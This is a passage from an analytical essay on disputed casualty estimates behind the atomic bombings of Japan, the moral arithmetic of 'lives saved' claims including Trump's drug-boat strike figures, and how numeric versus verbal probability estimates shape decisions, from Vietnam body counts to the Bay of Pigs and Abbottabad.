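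Historians had known about the memorandum for years, but Bernstein maintained that nothing proved Truman had seen it. Then Giangreco found the missing correspondence in the Truman Library. He describes in History News Network's *President Truman and the Atom Bomb Decision* how Truman wrote "From Herbert Hoover" across the top of the memorandum and sent it on about 4 June to Fred Vinson, who directed the war economy. On 9 June Truman had copies sent to Stimson, to the acting secretary of state, Joseph Grew, and to a former secretary of state, Cordell Hull, and asked each for a written analysis.

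Vinson, Hull and Grew did not dispute the estimate, though Hull called the paper an "appeasement proposal". Grew wrote that many people would die if the war were prolonged. Stimson, who replied after the White House meeting of 18 June, expected "a more bitter finish fight than in Germany".

Giangreco has shown that an estimate of at least half a million American deaths reached Truman two months before Hiroshima. The advisers' silence about the estimate is weaker evidence that anyone accepted it, because Grew and Hull were diplomats responding to a proposal about surrender terms.

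The discovery does not answer Bernstein's other objections. Truman later said that Marshall had given him the high figure, but Bernstein found no document from 1945 in which Marshall or any other military adviser did so. Hoover had no part in planning the invasion, although a former archivist at his presidential library thinks he probably took the number from Pentagon intelligence officers who briefed him. Bernstein also argues that half a million deaths is implausible given the size of the American force. That is about two-thirds of the 766,700 troops assigned to Kyushu. The later landing near Tokyo would have involved more troops, and replacements would have added to both forces, so the number is possible, but only if the campaign had been much longer or bloodier than the army was planning.

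The army staff did comment on Hoover's number, and both sides cite the comment. Stimson had given an unsigned paper by Hoover to General Thomas Handy, the army's deputy chief of staff. Handy noted that he did not know the author but understood him to be an economist. On 4 June his staff replied that the estimated loss of 500,000 lives "under our present plan of campaign" was "entirely too high". Marshall passed the reply to Stimson on 7 June with his "general agreement". *The David McCullough Nobody Knows*, by the journalist Philip Nobile in History News Network, quotes these papers.

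Bernstein and Walker read the staff's analysis as a plain rejection of the number by the people who knew the plans best. Giangreco stresses the qualification "under the present plan of campaign". By his account, those were the only words apart from the headings that the staff underlined in an analysis of some 550 words. The plan covered southern Kyushu, the Tokyo region and several coastal areas, and the fighting on Okinawa was not going as planned at the time. In his reading, the staff rejected the number for an invasion that went as intended and hinted that a longer one might bring far greater losses.

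The qualification does limit what the staff rejected. Walker, in Time's *Harry Truman's Atomic Bomb Decision*, likewise thinks Hoover meant an invasion of the whole Japanese mainland, whereas the planners expected Japan to surrender after the landings on Kyushu or perhaps Honshu. But in the passages either side quotes, the staff gave no number for a longer campaign, so their comment does not support Hoover's figure. Giangreco also describes the staff as objecting that a million dead was twice the army's own estimate, which would put that estimate at half a million. But in the sentence Nobile quotes, the staff called even half a million too high.

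The staff wrote the comment five days before Truman sent out his copies, so it could not have been part of the response to his request, although Giangreco and Walker both present it that way. It must have concerned an earlier paper that Hoover had given Stimson. Marshall addressed his note to Stimson, and none of these accounts shows that Truman read it, so Truman may have had Hoover's number without the army's correction.

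### What Truman believed

Robert Ferrell, who edited Truman's private papers, concluded from the correspondence that Truman "was exercised about the 500,000 figure". Giangreco goes further and treats Hoover's memorandum as the reason for the meeting on 18 June. The replies from Hull and Grew arrived on 13 June, and Leahy called the meeting on 14 June. The timing suggests a connection, but the reason Leahy gave in his memo was that Truman wanted to prepare for his talks with Churchill and Stalin. The minutes do not mention Hoover's number.

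Giangreco still finds a high estimate in the meeting. He argues that Leahy based his 35 per cent figure for Okinawa on total ground losses of at least 65,000, including men who had collapsed from exhaustion or psychological strain, and that everyone present could apply the percentage to the 766,700 troops planned for Kyushu. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his research adds that nobody disputed Leahy's view, but according to the minutes, King did.

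Leahy's diary entry for that day is also evidence against this reading. He wrote that Marshall expected no more than 63,000 casualties among 190,000 combat troops. That rate, 33 per cent, is close to Leahy's own, but it applies to a much smaller force. If the entry is right, Truman's advisers had in mind a casualty figure less than a quarter of the 268,000 obtained by applying 35 per cent to the whole force.

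Readers also disagree about what Truman meant when he said at the meeting that the operation was "practically creating another Okinawa". Giangreco takes this as a conclusion about casualties. MacEachin notes that the others had just been discussing Kyushu as a base for air attacks, and that Truman may have been welcoming a base like Okinawa but closer to Japan. Either way, Truman made his fear of heavy losses clear at the end of the meeting, but no record from the time shows which estimate, if any, he accepted.

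### An estimate made for another decision

The planners prepared the June estimates to help Truman decide whether to invade. The night before the meeting, he wrote in his diary that the choice was to invade Japan or to "bomb and blockade", which meant conventional bombing. Inkstick's *What Oppenheimer Misses About the Decision to Drop the Bomb* observes that the minutes do not record a choice between invading and using atomic bombs. After the war, the expected casualties of the invasion he had approved became the justification for a different decision, the use of atomic bombs.

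The decision about the atomic bomb was largely made separately. On 1 June the Interim Committee, an advisory group that Stimson chaired, recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, against a military-industrial target. That was two weeks before the Joint War Plans Committee finished its casualty table. MacEachin concludes that the decision had effectively been made before Truman reached Potsdam. He found no mention of the growing garrison on Kyushu in the records of what American leaders said about the bomb at Potsdam.

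Still, the two decisions were closely related. The same few men dealt with both, and Stimson told the June meeting that he hoped for "some fruitful accomplishment through other means" than invasion. On 2 July he urged Truman to offer Japan terms because he feared the losses of an invasion. MacEachin believes American leaders saw the bomb as a way to end the war quickly, and so avoid an invasion, limit Soviet influence after the war and escape a debate about softening the surrender terms. A forecast prepared for the first decision could therefore have affected the second. But there is no sign that anyone gave Truman the committee's table for either decision, so it cannot explain what he did.

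Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, rejects the picture of a president weighing the bomb against an invasion. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's summary, *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), reports his view that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and that the one major decision he did make was a different one that he did not fully understand. Wellerstein (2023), in *Henry Stimson didn’t go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*, had already identified Kyoto as the key to Truman's role. Stimson fought to keep the city off the target list, and Truman supported him. Wellerstein argues that Truman came away believing the bomb would hit a purely military target instead of a city.

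The order to Spaatz fits this account, since Handy issued it with the approval of Stimson and Marshall, without mentioning Truman's. But Truman told Cate that the final decision had been "in my hands". If Wellerstein is right that Truman never made the choice to use the bomb, casualty estimates cannot have moved him to make it, though they might still have influenced Stimson and Marshall.

The best reply to all these doubts is that a leader can act out of fear of heavy losses without an agreed estimate. Truman had good reason to fear them. Giangreco counts an average of 65,000 casualties a month in the army alone during the hardest fighting of 1944 and 1945. On the day Truman met Hoover, Grew warned the president that if the Japanese fought to the last man, the cost in American lives would be "unpredictable". *Operation Iceberg* (Patterson, 2025), a history of the battle of Okinawa, argues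 that the terrible losses there encouraged American leaders to use the bomb. Walker rejects all the high postwar figures but agrees that Truman wanted above all to end the war quickly, and thinks that saving far fewer lives was "ample reason" for him.

Fear is a convincing explanation of why Truman wanted the war to end without an invasion, and it needs no evidence that anyone expected half a million deaths. But it can't show how many people the bombs saved. If 20,000 deaths would have been enough to persuade Truman, the larger figure isn't needed to explain his choice. The figure still matters a great deal to the moral argument, because the two bombs killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians, and many people who would accept that to prevent 500,000 deaths would not accept it to prevent 20,000.

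### Whether the estimates were accurate

Miles concluded in 1985 that the bombs had prevented no more than about 20,000 American deaths, and perhaps none. Skates found no support in the wartime records for the huge casualty figures that leaders later claimed. Bernstein noted that the planners' highest estimate was 46,000 killed. But the planners had assumed far fewer Japanese troops on Kyushu than were actually there.

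By early August, American analysts believed that Kyushu had more than six times as many Japanese ground troops as Okinawa had when the battle there began. American casualties on Okinawa had reached 49,000. MacEachin thinks officials such as Leahy would have had a strong case for expecting well over twice as many on Kyushu. If casualties had risen in proportion to the garrison, they would have reached about 294,000. If one in five of those casualties had died, the dead would have numbered roughly 59,000, three times the 19,000 implied by the June table for southern Kyushu but far fewer than half a million. This calculation leaves out the Tokyo landing and assumes that the whole garrison would have fought.

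A larger garrison also made the invasion less likely. Frank argues that the intercepted messages were destroying support for the Kyushu landing, especially in the navy. The Joint Chiefs were about to discuss alternatives when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. Walker believes that Japan would almost certainly have surrendered before November without the atomic bombs, in which case there would have been no invasion casualties. Even an accurate estimate of invasion casualties could therefore be a poor measure of how many lives the bombs saved.

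Newman, one of Truman's firmest defenders, credits the bombs with saving "many thousand" Americans, probably 100,000 Japanese and hundreds of thousands of people elsewhere in Asia. He does not rely on the claim that they saved half a million American lives.

### The Smithsonian exhibition

The dispute became a national controversy in 1994, when the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum in Washington was preparing to exhibit the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima. Veterans objected that the museum's script was unfair to the Americans who had fought Japan. By then, revisionist historians and opponents of nuclear weapons tended to prefer low casualty figures, while veterans and military historians generally supported high ones.

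David McCullough, author of the bestselling biography *Truman* (1992), was one of the authorities people cited for a high number. He had written that a memorandum by General Handy of 4 June 1945 estimated that America would save 500,000 to 1,000,000 lives by avoiding an invasion. The estimate was Hoover's, and Handy's staff had rejected it. When Nobile challenged him, McCullough answered that such figures had at least circulated at the highest level. That was true, but readers of the book would have thought that the army believed them. The newsletter *Defense Week* reported the error in October 1994, and McCullough said that he regretted it.

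The museum's director, Martin Harwit, spent months negotiating the script with the American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation. In January 1995, after Bernstein pointed him to Leahy's diary, he told the Legion that he would lower the script's estimate of invasion casualties from more than 200,000 to 63,000. The Legion called for the exhibition to be cancelled, and before the end of the month the Smithsonian replaced it with a much simpler display of the aircraft.

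Newman later read the museum's files and accused the curators of promising a balanced exhibition while planning a critical one. He also found letters from Chinese Americans who complained that the script left them out. He estimated that about 400,000 Asians and Pacific islanders under Japanese occupation were dying each month in the last phase of the war. Neither the veterans' figure nor the museum's included any of these deaths.

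## What a claim of lives saved is compared with

Defenders of the atomic bombings disagree about the casualty figure but mostly share the form of their argument. Leaders have used the same form to defend many other acts. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Without the act, N people would have died who in fact lived.
2. The act killed fewer than N people.
3. No other available course would have killed fewer people than the act did.
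4. Therefore the act was justified.

In public, people usually state the first two steps and leave out the third. Suppose a surgeon amputates a leg to stop an infection that would have killed the patient. The operation saved a life compared with doing nothing. But if a week of antibiotics would have cured the infection, the patient lost the leg unnecessarily, and even an exact death rate for untreated infections wouldn't show that.

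The conclusion also depends on the moral assumption, missing from the list, that a course of action is justified if it leads to the fewest deaths, whoever dies and however they are killed. That assumption conflicts with the law of war, and many philosophers do not accept it.

### The alternatives to the bombs

In the summer of 1945 the United States could have invaded Japan, kept up the blockade and conventional bombing, offered to let the emperor stay, waited for the Soviet Union to declare war, or combined these options. Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, points out that American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a powerful addition to the other options, never as a substitute for them. They planned to continue the blockade and bombing, and to land the army in November if Japan had not surrendered by then. The atomic bomb might make the landing unnecessary.

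The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official investigation of the effects of the air war, made the boldest claim for blockade and bombing. It concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, even if the atomic bombs had not been dropped, the Soviet Union had not attacked and no invasion had been planned. Newman, in his essay for History News Network, finds this absurd. The survey's thousand staff spent three months in Japan, and he thinks at most twenty of them knew any Japanese. The historian Gian Gentile found that the survey's own reports, read together, implied that the atomic bomb led Japan, already aware it was defeated, to surrender.

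Edward Fuller revived the case for the blockade in 2023, arguing that lack of oil had paralysed Japan's armed forces. Bernstein checked this against the survey's figures and calculated that Japan would still have had about 608,000 barrels of aviation fuel on 1 November, while 11,000 suicide flights against the invasion fleet would have needed only about 60,000. Nobody knows how much of that fuel could have reached the airfields. But Bernstein's main objection, which would hold even if Japan had run out of fuel, is that surrender is a political decision. Leaders who face certain defeat often fight on because they may lose their power or their lives if they surrender. We therefore can't infer from economic data when Japan's government would have surrendered, even if the data show that it had lost the war.

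Bernstein nevertheless thinks the bombs were very probably unnecessary. In his view, Soviet entry and softer terms for the emperor, on top of the blockade and conventional bombing, would probably have produced a surrender before 1 November, although he says this cannot be rigorously proved. Newman cites the Japanese historian Sadao Asada against this view. According to Asada, the Soviet attack was a less direct shock than the bombs, and the emperor's position was not the only obstacle, because the military also refused an occupation, war crimes trials and forced disarmament. These are good reasons to doubt that either Soviet entry or softer terms would have been enough alone, but they are weaker against Bernstein's proposal, which combines the two and allows nearly three months for them to work. If Bernstein is right, the bombs prevented no invasion deaths, however accurate the June estimates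 were.

### Deaths during a delay

An alternative that avoids an invasion can still lead to a great many deaths if it takes longer. Newman estimated that some 400,000 people a month, or roughly 100,000 a week, were dying in the parts of Asia and the Pacific under Japanese occupation. They were dying whether or not there was a major battle, so a slower end to the war would have meant more deaths.

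Bernstein, who does not defend the bombings, uses Newman's figure against Fuller. Fuller had treated the bombs as unnecessary if Japan would have surrendered before the November landing, as though it made no difference whether the surrender came on 15 August or eleven weeks later, on 31 October. Bernstein adds that if the war had continued into early 1946, the further deaths among Asian civilians could have approached two million.

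The table lists American, Japanese and other Asian deaths separately for three ways the war could have ended without atomic bombs. The American figures for the invasion cover only southern Kyushu. The lower figure comes from the planners' June table, and the higher one rests on the assumption that losses grew in proportion to the Japanese garrison.

| Ending without atomic bombs | Further American deaths | Further Japanese deaths | Further deaths in occupied Asia |
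|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on Kyushu, surrender early in 1946 | 19,000 to 59,000, plus losses elsewhere | No agreed figure; the garrison alone was 900,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Surrender on 31 October, no landing | Continuing losses, but none from a landing | Eleven more weeks of bombing and hunger | About 1 million |
| Surrender at the end of August | Few | Two more weeks of bombing and hunger | About 200,000 |

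Any lives saved must be compared with the number of people the two bombs killed, which Bernstein puts between just over 110,000 and nearly 200,000. Someone who counts only American lives can ignore almost all of these deaths, and would prefer the bombs to any alternative that killed more than a few Americans. If Japanese lives count too, a defender of the bombs has to show that the alternative would have killed more than 110,000 to 200,000 Americans and Japanese, which is plausible for an invasion but much less certain for a surrender in September. When deaths in occupied Asia are also counted, the bombs reduced the total if they shortened the war by about two weeks.

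That makes Newman's argument the strongest version of the claim that the bombs saved lives, and it does not depend on an invasion. It also challenges Bernstein's conclusion, because a surrender in late October would have made the landing unnecessary but, at the cited death rate, would have come after another million deaths.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Newman's rate of 400,000 deaths a month is a rough estimate, and many of those deaths came from hunger and economic collapse, which a surrender does not end immediately. Only the deaths that an earlier surrender would have prevented should count. Second, if 100,000 people were dying every week, leaders had reason to try everything that might have ended the war sooner. An offer on the emperor's position in June, six weeks or more before the first bomb was ready, might have failed, but they would have lost very little by making it.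 Newman's figure therefore supports using the bombs over a slower way of ending the war, but it is also a reason to fault the leaders for not trying a faster one.

Totals also do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Bernstein quotes the philosopher A. C. Grayling, who compared killing civilians to save soldiers with a soldier using a civilian as a shield. The comparison works against a defence that counts only American troops, but it has less force against Newman, since most of the people he wants to count were civilians too.

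### From the sum to the justification

In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed to give Truman an honorary degree. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught there, spoke against it, and only three or four colleagues supported her. She explained her reasons in a self-published pamphlet, *Mr. Truman's Degree* (Anscombe, 1956). In it she agreed that, "given the conditions", the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives.

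Her main objection was that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, however good the end. By "innocent" she meant people who are not doing harm, whatever their personal virtues. They neither fight nor supply fighters with the means of fighting. A farmer whose wheat may feed soldiers is innocent, and so is a soldier who has surrendered. She was not a pacifist. She accepted that an attack on a munitions factory may kill civilians without being murder if it is carried out as carefully as possible, because the attack does not depend on their deaths to succeed. She argued that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were murder because they used civilian deaths as a means to their end.

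Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, doubts that Anscombe can separate intended deaths from merely foreseen ones in this way, even in the factory case. The distinction is difficult in borderline cases, but Anscombe anticipated this and argued that some acts are clearly on one side of a line even if it may be hard to draw exactly. Bombing whole cities to shock a government into surrender is about as far from the factory case as an attack can be.

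Anscombe also objected that an invasion was the alternative only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, which she called "the root of all evil". According to Oxford University Press' *G.E.M. Anscombe on the evil of demanding unconditional surrender in war*, she saw a danger that a government could make a demand its enemy was sure to refuse, then blame the enemy for everything that followed. In terms of the four steps, the Allies ruled out some of the available courses in advance, which left only terrible ones.

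This objection depends on historical facts, and critics have disputed the ones Anscombe relied on. She wrote that Truman knew of two Japanese attempts to negotiate peace. According to a reply published by History News Network, decoded cables show nothing close to an offer of surrender, and the terms in the Potsdam Declaration were explicit. The same reply treats killing innocent people as presumptively wrong, which leaves room for exceptions. Crooked Timber's *Kamm versus Anscombe* (2007) defends her with an example aimed at one of her critics, the writer Oliver Kamm. In the example, Kamm is pursuing a policy that would kill many people, and others could make him give it up by killing innocent people one after another. Those killings would be murder even if they worked. The example supports her main objection but doesn't address whether Japan was ready to negotiate.

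Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), allows an exception that Anscombe does not. In a "supreme emergency", when a country faces imminent defeat by an enemy as monstrous as Nazi Germany, its leaders may have to override the ban on attacking civilians. He thinks Britain may have been in that position early in the war, but that the United States was not in 1945, because it was winning and only the terms on which the war would end were undecided. If total victory over Japan required killing so many civilians, Walzer argues, the Americans should have settled for less, and they owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation first.

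Walzer also pointed out that the Americans themselves were threatening some of the slaughter that the bombs were supposed to prevent, including more fire raids on Japanese cities. A general who threatens to burn three villages and then burns only one has not saved the other two. This problem does not affect the deaths that Newman counts, because Japan's occupation was causing them.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reply that the people dying in occupied China were as innocent as the people of Hiroshima. If the bombs were the quickest way to save a million of them, Anscombe's rule would have required Truman to let them die to avoid killing innocent people himself. Consequentialists can also judge the demand for unconditional surrender by its results, like any other policy. Newman cites the historian John Dower, who thought that a conditional surrender might have let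 Japan's old leaders block the reforms of the occupation. If so, softer terms would have saved lives in 1945 but left Japan less free afterward.

However, the reply depends on accurate forecasts, and a consequentialist has reason to worry about those. Leaders who are allowed to kill civilians whenever the expected total favours it will be tempted to produce estimates that favour it. According to the Oxford University Press essay, a defender can always pick some set of effects, over some period, that justifies a decision, as with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A consequentialist can answer by fixing the period and the alternatives before acting, and by keeping a near-absolute rule against killing civilians because exceptions so often rest on bad estimates. In practice, that position is close to Walzer's.

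### The claim about drug boats

On 2 September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that it accused of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. President Donald Trump soon defended the strikes by claiming that they saved lives. *Fact check*, a CNN article by Dale from early October, quotes him telling an audience that "every boat kills about 25,000 people". On 7 October Trump said the strikes had probably saved at least 100,000 American and Canadian lives. He made the claim most fully at a press conference on 15 October: "Every boat that we knock out we save 25,000 American lives". He added that it was rough, but that the loss was three people against 25,000 saved.

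Three deaths per boat is a fair estimate. According to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), the strike of 30 November 2026 was the 73rd that the military had disclosed, and the Associated Press had counted at least 246 people killed in the campaign, or between three and four per strike. *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026) cites a slightly higher tally of 249, which includes 23 survivors who were not recovered from the sea.

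The argument fails because its figure of 25,000 lives saved per boat is implausibly high. Ramirez Uribe (2025), in *Fact-checking Donald Trump*, compared it with the roughly 73,000 people who died of drug overdoses in the United States between May 2024 and April 2025, before the first strike, when the military was letting every such boat through. If each boat caused 25,000 deaths, three boats would account for all of those deaths, from every drug and smuggling route. At Trump's rate, 73 strikes in 15 months would have saved 1,825,000 lives. *Drug overdose deaths fall in 42 states* (Becker's Behavioral Health) gives the official estimate for 2025 as 69,973 deaths, so the strikes would have prevented about 26 years' worth of overdose deaths.

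Overdose deaths have fallen since the strikes began, but they were already falling. CDC (2026), the US public health agency, estimated 67,798 deaths in the year to March 2026, about 9,500 fewer than in the year before. Even if the strikes caused that entire fall, together they would have saved fewer than half as many people as Trump claims for a single boat.

The administration has not shown how it arrived at 25,000. Politicians who make such claims about drug seizures usually divide the amount seized by a lethal dose of fentanyl, about 2 milligrams. By that method, 50 grams of pure fentanyl, roughly the weight of a golf ball, equals 25,000 lives saved. The calculation assumes that every dose would have reached a different person and killed them. It also assumes that smugglers do not replace what they lose, although Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told Ramirez Uribe's outlet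 that they replace part of it. Finally, it assumes that the boat was carrying fentanyl. Most of the fentanyl in the United States comes through Mexico, and the administration had released no evidence of what the boats were carrying, or how much.

The US Coast Guard has long stopped smuggling boats, seized the drugs and arrested the crews. If it can do that, it keeps the same drugs off the market without killing anyone, and the lives saved by destroying the cargo cannot justify killing the people on board. This third step of the argument still applies if a defender of the strikes gives up the 25,000 figure and argues that a boat's cargo need only cause four or five deaths to outweigh the deaths of its crew. That claim is far more believable, though Alene Kennedy-Hendricks, a health policy researcher, knows of no method for estimating deaths prevented from drug seizures.

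## Why numbers persuade, and when words persuade more

President Trump's figure of 25,000 lives per boat had no published calculation behind it, but it gave the strikes a defence that "many lives" would not have. Numbers often carry more authority than the evidence for them justifies, partly because officials need rules to protect them from blame, institutions reward people for producing certain figures, and people leave out doubts about a figure as they pass it up a hierarchy. The record of the last seventy years suggests that describing chances in words can do more harm than using numbers, although many intelligence officers have concluded that words are safer.

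### Officials whom outsiders distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that modern democracies appeal to numbers because their bureaucracies are weak, according to the summary in Rounded Globe's *Ted's Numbers*. This is nearly the reverse of the idea that confident experts brought numbers into government from science. Officials whom courts, legislators and newspapers can challenge cannot simply say that a dam is worth building. They have to show that personal preference did not decide the matter, and a fixed rule for calculating the answer helps them do so. On his faculty page, *Theodore Porter*, he describes this kind of objectivity as the use of rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective".

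People who trust one another have less need of such rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, cites Porter's example of high-energy physicists, who know each other's work so well that formal objectivity is secondary among them.

Suppose the general who attacked the port has to explain himself to a parliamentary inquiry. If he says he judged the losses acceptable, the inquiry will ask why it should trust his judgement. But if he says the standard method gave a forecast of 450 casualties and the limit was 500, the inquiry has to find fault with the method or the limit. Somebody also used judgement to choose the method and the limit, but probably years earlier and in another office.

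Porter's account fits limits and tallies better than forecasts. A forecast offers poor protection because events can prove it wrong, and the planners who deleted the casualty table from Truman's briefing paper in June 1945 evidently felt safer with no number at all. Numbers also don't have to hide the judgements behind them. According to the same review, people in environmental risk assessment argue openly about the values and assumptions in their calculations, and the field is stronger for it.

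### The body count

The war in Vietnam had few front lines, so American commanders could not show progress on a map and counted enemy dead instead. According to Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, the body count dates to at least 1951 in Korea, where the number of enemies killed became the main indicator of success. General William Westmoreland, who took command in Vietnam in 1964, claimed in his memoir that he "abhorred" the term and that journalists who wanted accurate casualty statistics had forced it on the military. The Korean precedent makes this hard to believe, though it is much the kind of excuse Porter would predict.

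From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta. The article *A My Lai a Month* gives the division's official results as 10,899 enemy killed, 267 Americans killed and 748 weapons captured. That is about 41 enemy dead for each American killed, and about one weapon for every 15 enemy dead.

The small number of weapons made people suspicious. An account of the operation on a Montclair State University page quotes one of the division's officers, who said the guerrillas were shot before they could reach their weapons. A spokesman for the US command said many guerrillas had no weapons of their own. The account rejects both explanations, citing overwhelming evidence that nearly all the guerrillas were well armed, and concludes that many of the dead were civilians. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia,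 reports that the army's own inspector general put civilian casualties at 5,000 or more.

It also quotes a man who commanded a battalion in the operation. He said that innocent civilians died because of the "drive to have the highest count in the land", for which he blamed Ewell and another senior officer, Hunt. One man's testimony does not prove that the army promoted officers for their counts, but it shows how rewarding a high count can lead soldiers to kill more people, even if nobody falsifies a report. A dead farmer added as much to the count as a dead guerrilla, and a suspect whom the soldiers let go added nothing. In some areas the rules allowed soldiers to shoot anyone they found.

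The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US command introduced in 1967, had a milder form of the same problem. American advisers graded the hamlets in their districts every month on security and development. They were also responsible for improving those hamlets, so a bad grade reflected badly on their own work. Inflating a grade killed nobody directly, but it could mislead anyone who used the grades to judge where the war was going well.

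Outsiders could challenge the results of Speedy Express because the army also published the number of captured weapons, which was harder to inflate than the body count. Without that figure, critics would have had much less evidence.

### The "fair chance" in Cuba

A staff may write twenty pages about an operation, of which the general reads two and the minister hears one sentence. Doubts rarely reach the minister. In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent their evaluation of the plan to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The State Department has since published it as *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

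The evaluation's seventeen conclusions and long annexes contain a good deal of bad news. The exiles had about 1,000 men, while Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000. Of the 826 men in the ground force, only 18 were assigned to handle supplies. None of the rifle companies had practised landing from the sea. The Chiefs knew about the exiles' fighting quality only from second-hand and third-hand reports. Without a popular uprising or reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The seventeenth conclusion was that, despite these shortcomings, the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

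Kennedy and his closest advisers discussed the evaluation on 8 February, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. In *War and Chance*, Friedman describes how senior officials repeatedly cited the Chiefs' judgement over the following weeks as they debated whether to go ahead. By then the plan was no longer the one the Chiefs had evaluated, which was a landing near the town of Trinidad. The exiles landed in April at the Bay of Pigs instead, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Ultimate success had depended on an uprising, but the CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had had "no intelligence evidence" that large numbers of Cubans could or would join the invaders, as the National Security Archive (2026) recounts.

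One of the details left out was the Chiefs' agreed estimate that the chance of success was about 30 per cent, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, said he had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouraging, and later resented that his military advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly. In 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted on using figures. Both this paper and Insurance Thought Leadership's *I'm Betting You Won't Hit That Number* rely on Peter Wyden's 1979 history for the story, but the latter gives the odds as three to one against, or 25 per cent.

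Kennedy's reading was ordinary. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a training workshop where participants had to put a percentage on the same phrase. Their answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The median was 60, about twice what the Chiefs had meant.

A figure of 30 per cent might not have stopped the invasion. A president can reasonably take a 30 per cent chance if success is valuable enough and failure would do little enough harm, and the Chiefs had suggested in their paper that a defeated force could retreat to the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. But Kennedy would have had to decide that the invasion was worth attempting at those odds, and his advisers could not so comfortably have quoted the Chiefs in support of the plan.

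### Tying words to percentages

The CIA had run into this problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 an intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to oversee the estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, since he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. They had understood it differently, and their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

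Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five expressions to percentages.

| Expression | Chance that the event happens | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

On this scale the Joint Chiefs would have had to write that the Cuban plan would probably not succeed.

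Kent kept "possible" for cases where the evidence did not allow any odds. He wanted analysts to stop attaching adjectives to it, because "serious possibility" suggests odds without stating them. He also warned readers to consider the chance of the opposite outcome that each expression implied. If an estimate called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down an American spy plane, there was still about one chance in four that he would.

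Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that the table gave ordinary language a false precision. He had little patience with them but conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by his CIA colleague Wark, supports this. It found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. A table at the back of a report helps only readers who consult it. When the CIA later republished Kent's essay, an introductory note said that his efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

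### The compound in Abbottabad

Percentages can confuse a president too. In the spring of 2011, American intelligence officers suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects published accounts of what advisers told President Obama. The leader of the CIA team searching for bin Laden put the chance that he was there as high as 95 per cent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60 per cent. Most estimates were about 80 per cent, and a few were as low as 40 or even 30. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he settled on roughly 50/50.

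Friedman and Zeckhauser think he went too low. If 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equally believable, the sensible estimate is their average, 69 per cent. They illustrate this with two urns, one with 40 per cent red marbles and the other with 80 per cent. Someone who draws from an urn without knowing which it is has a 60 per cent chance of a red marble, and acting on any other figure means treating one urn as more likely than the other. The lowest estimate also deserved less weight than the rest, because it came from a team told to argue against the evidence. Friedman told WUSF (2014) that calling it a coin flip gave the most weight to the least credible estimates.

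The average is less exact than it looks. It counts each figure once, although most of the advisers were near 80 per cent, and it works only if they had all seen the same evidence. If two analysts have each found a different sign of an attack, the combined chance may be higher than either of them thinks. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this. They mainly argue that analysts should agree on a single probability before they brief the president, because they can judge better than he can which of their colleagues to believe. They also think an analyst always has some probability in mind, even when the evidence is thin, so Kent's bare "possible" leaves out information the reader could use.

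They would also tell the president how far the estimate might move if he waited. In two of their examples, the chance is 70 per cent today. In the first, the agencies have run out of ways to learn more, and in a month the figure will be between 60 and 80. In the second, there is a 50 per cent chance that a month's work will settle the question one way or the other. The president has a strong reason to wait only in the second case. When nobody can reverse a decision, how far the estimate might move can matter more than whether it is 60 or 70 per cent.

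This advice applies only to the probability of a single event. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that analysts should not reduce a range of possible outcomes, such as the number of casualties in an operation, to one figure.

### Experiments with officials

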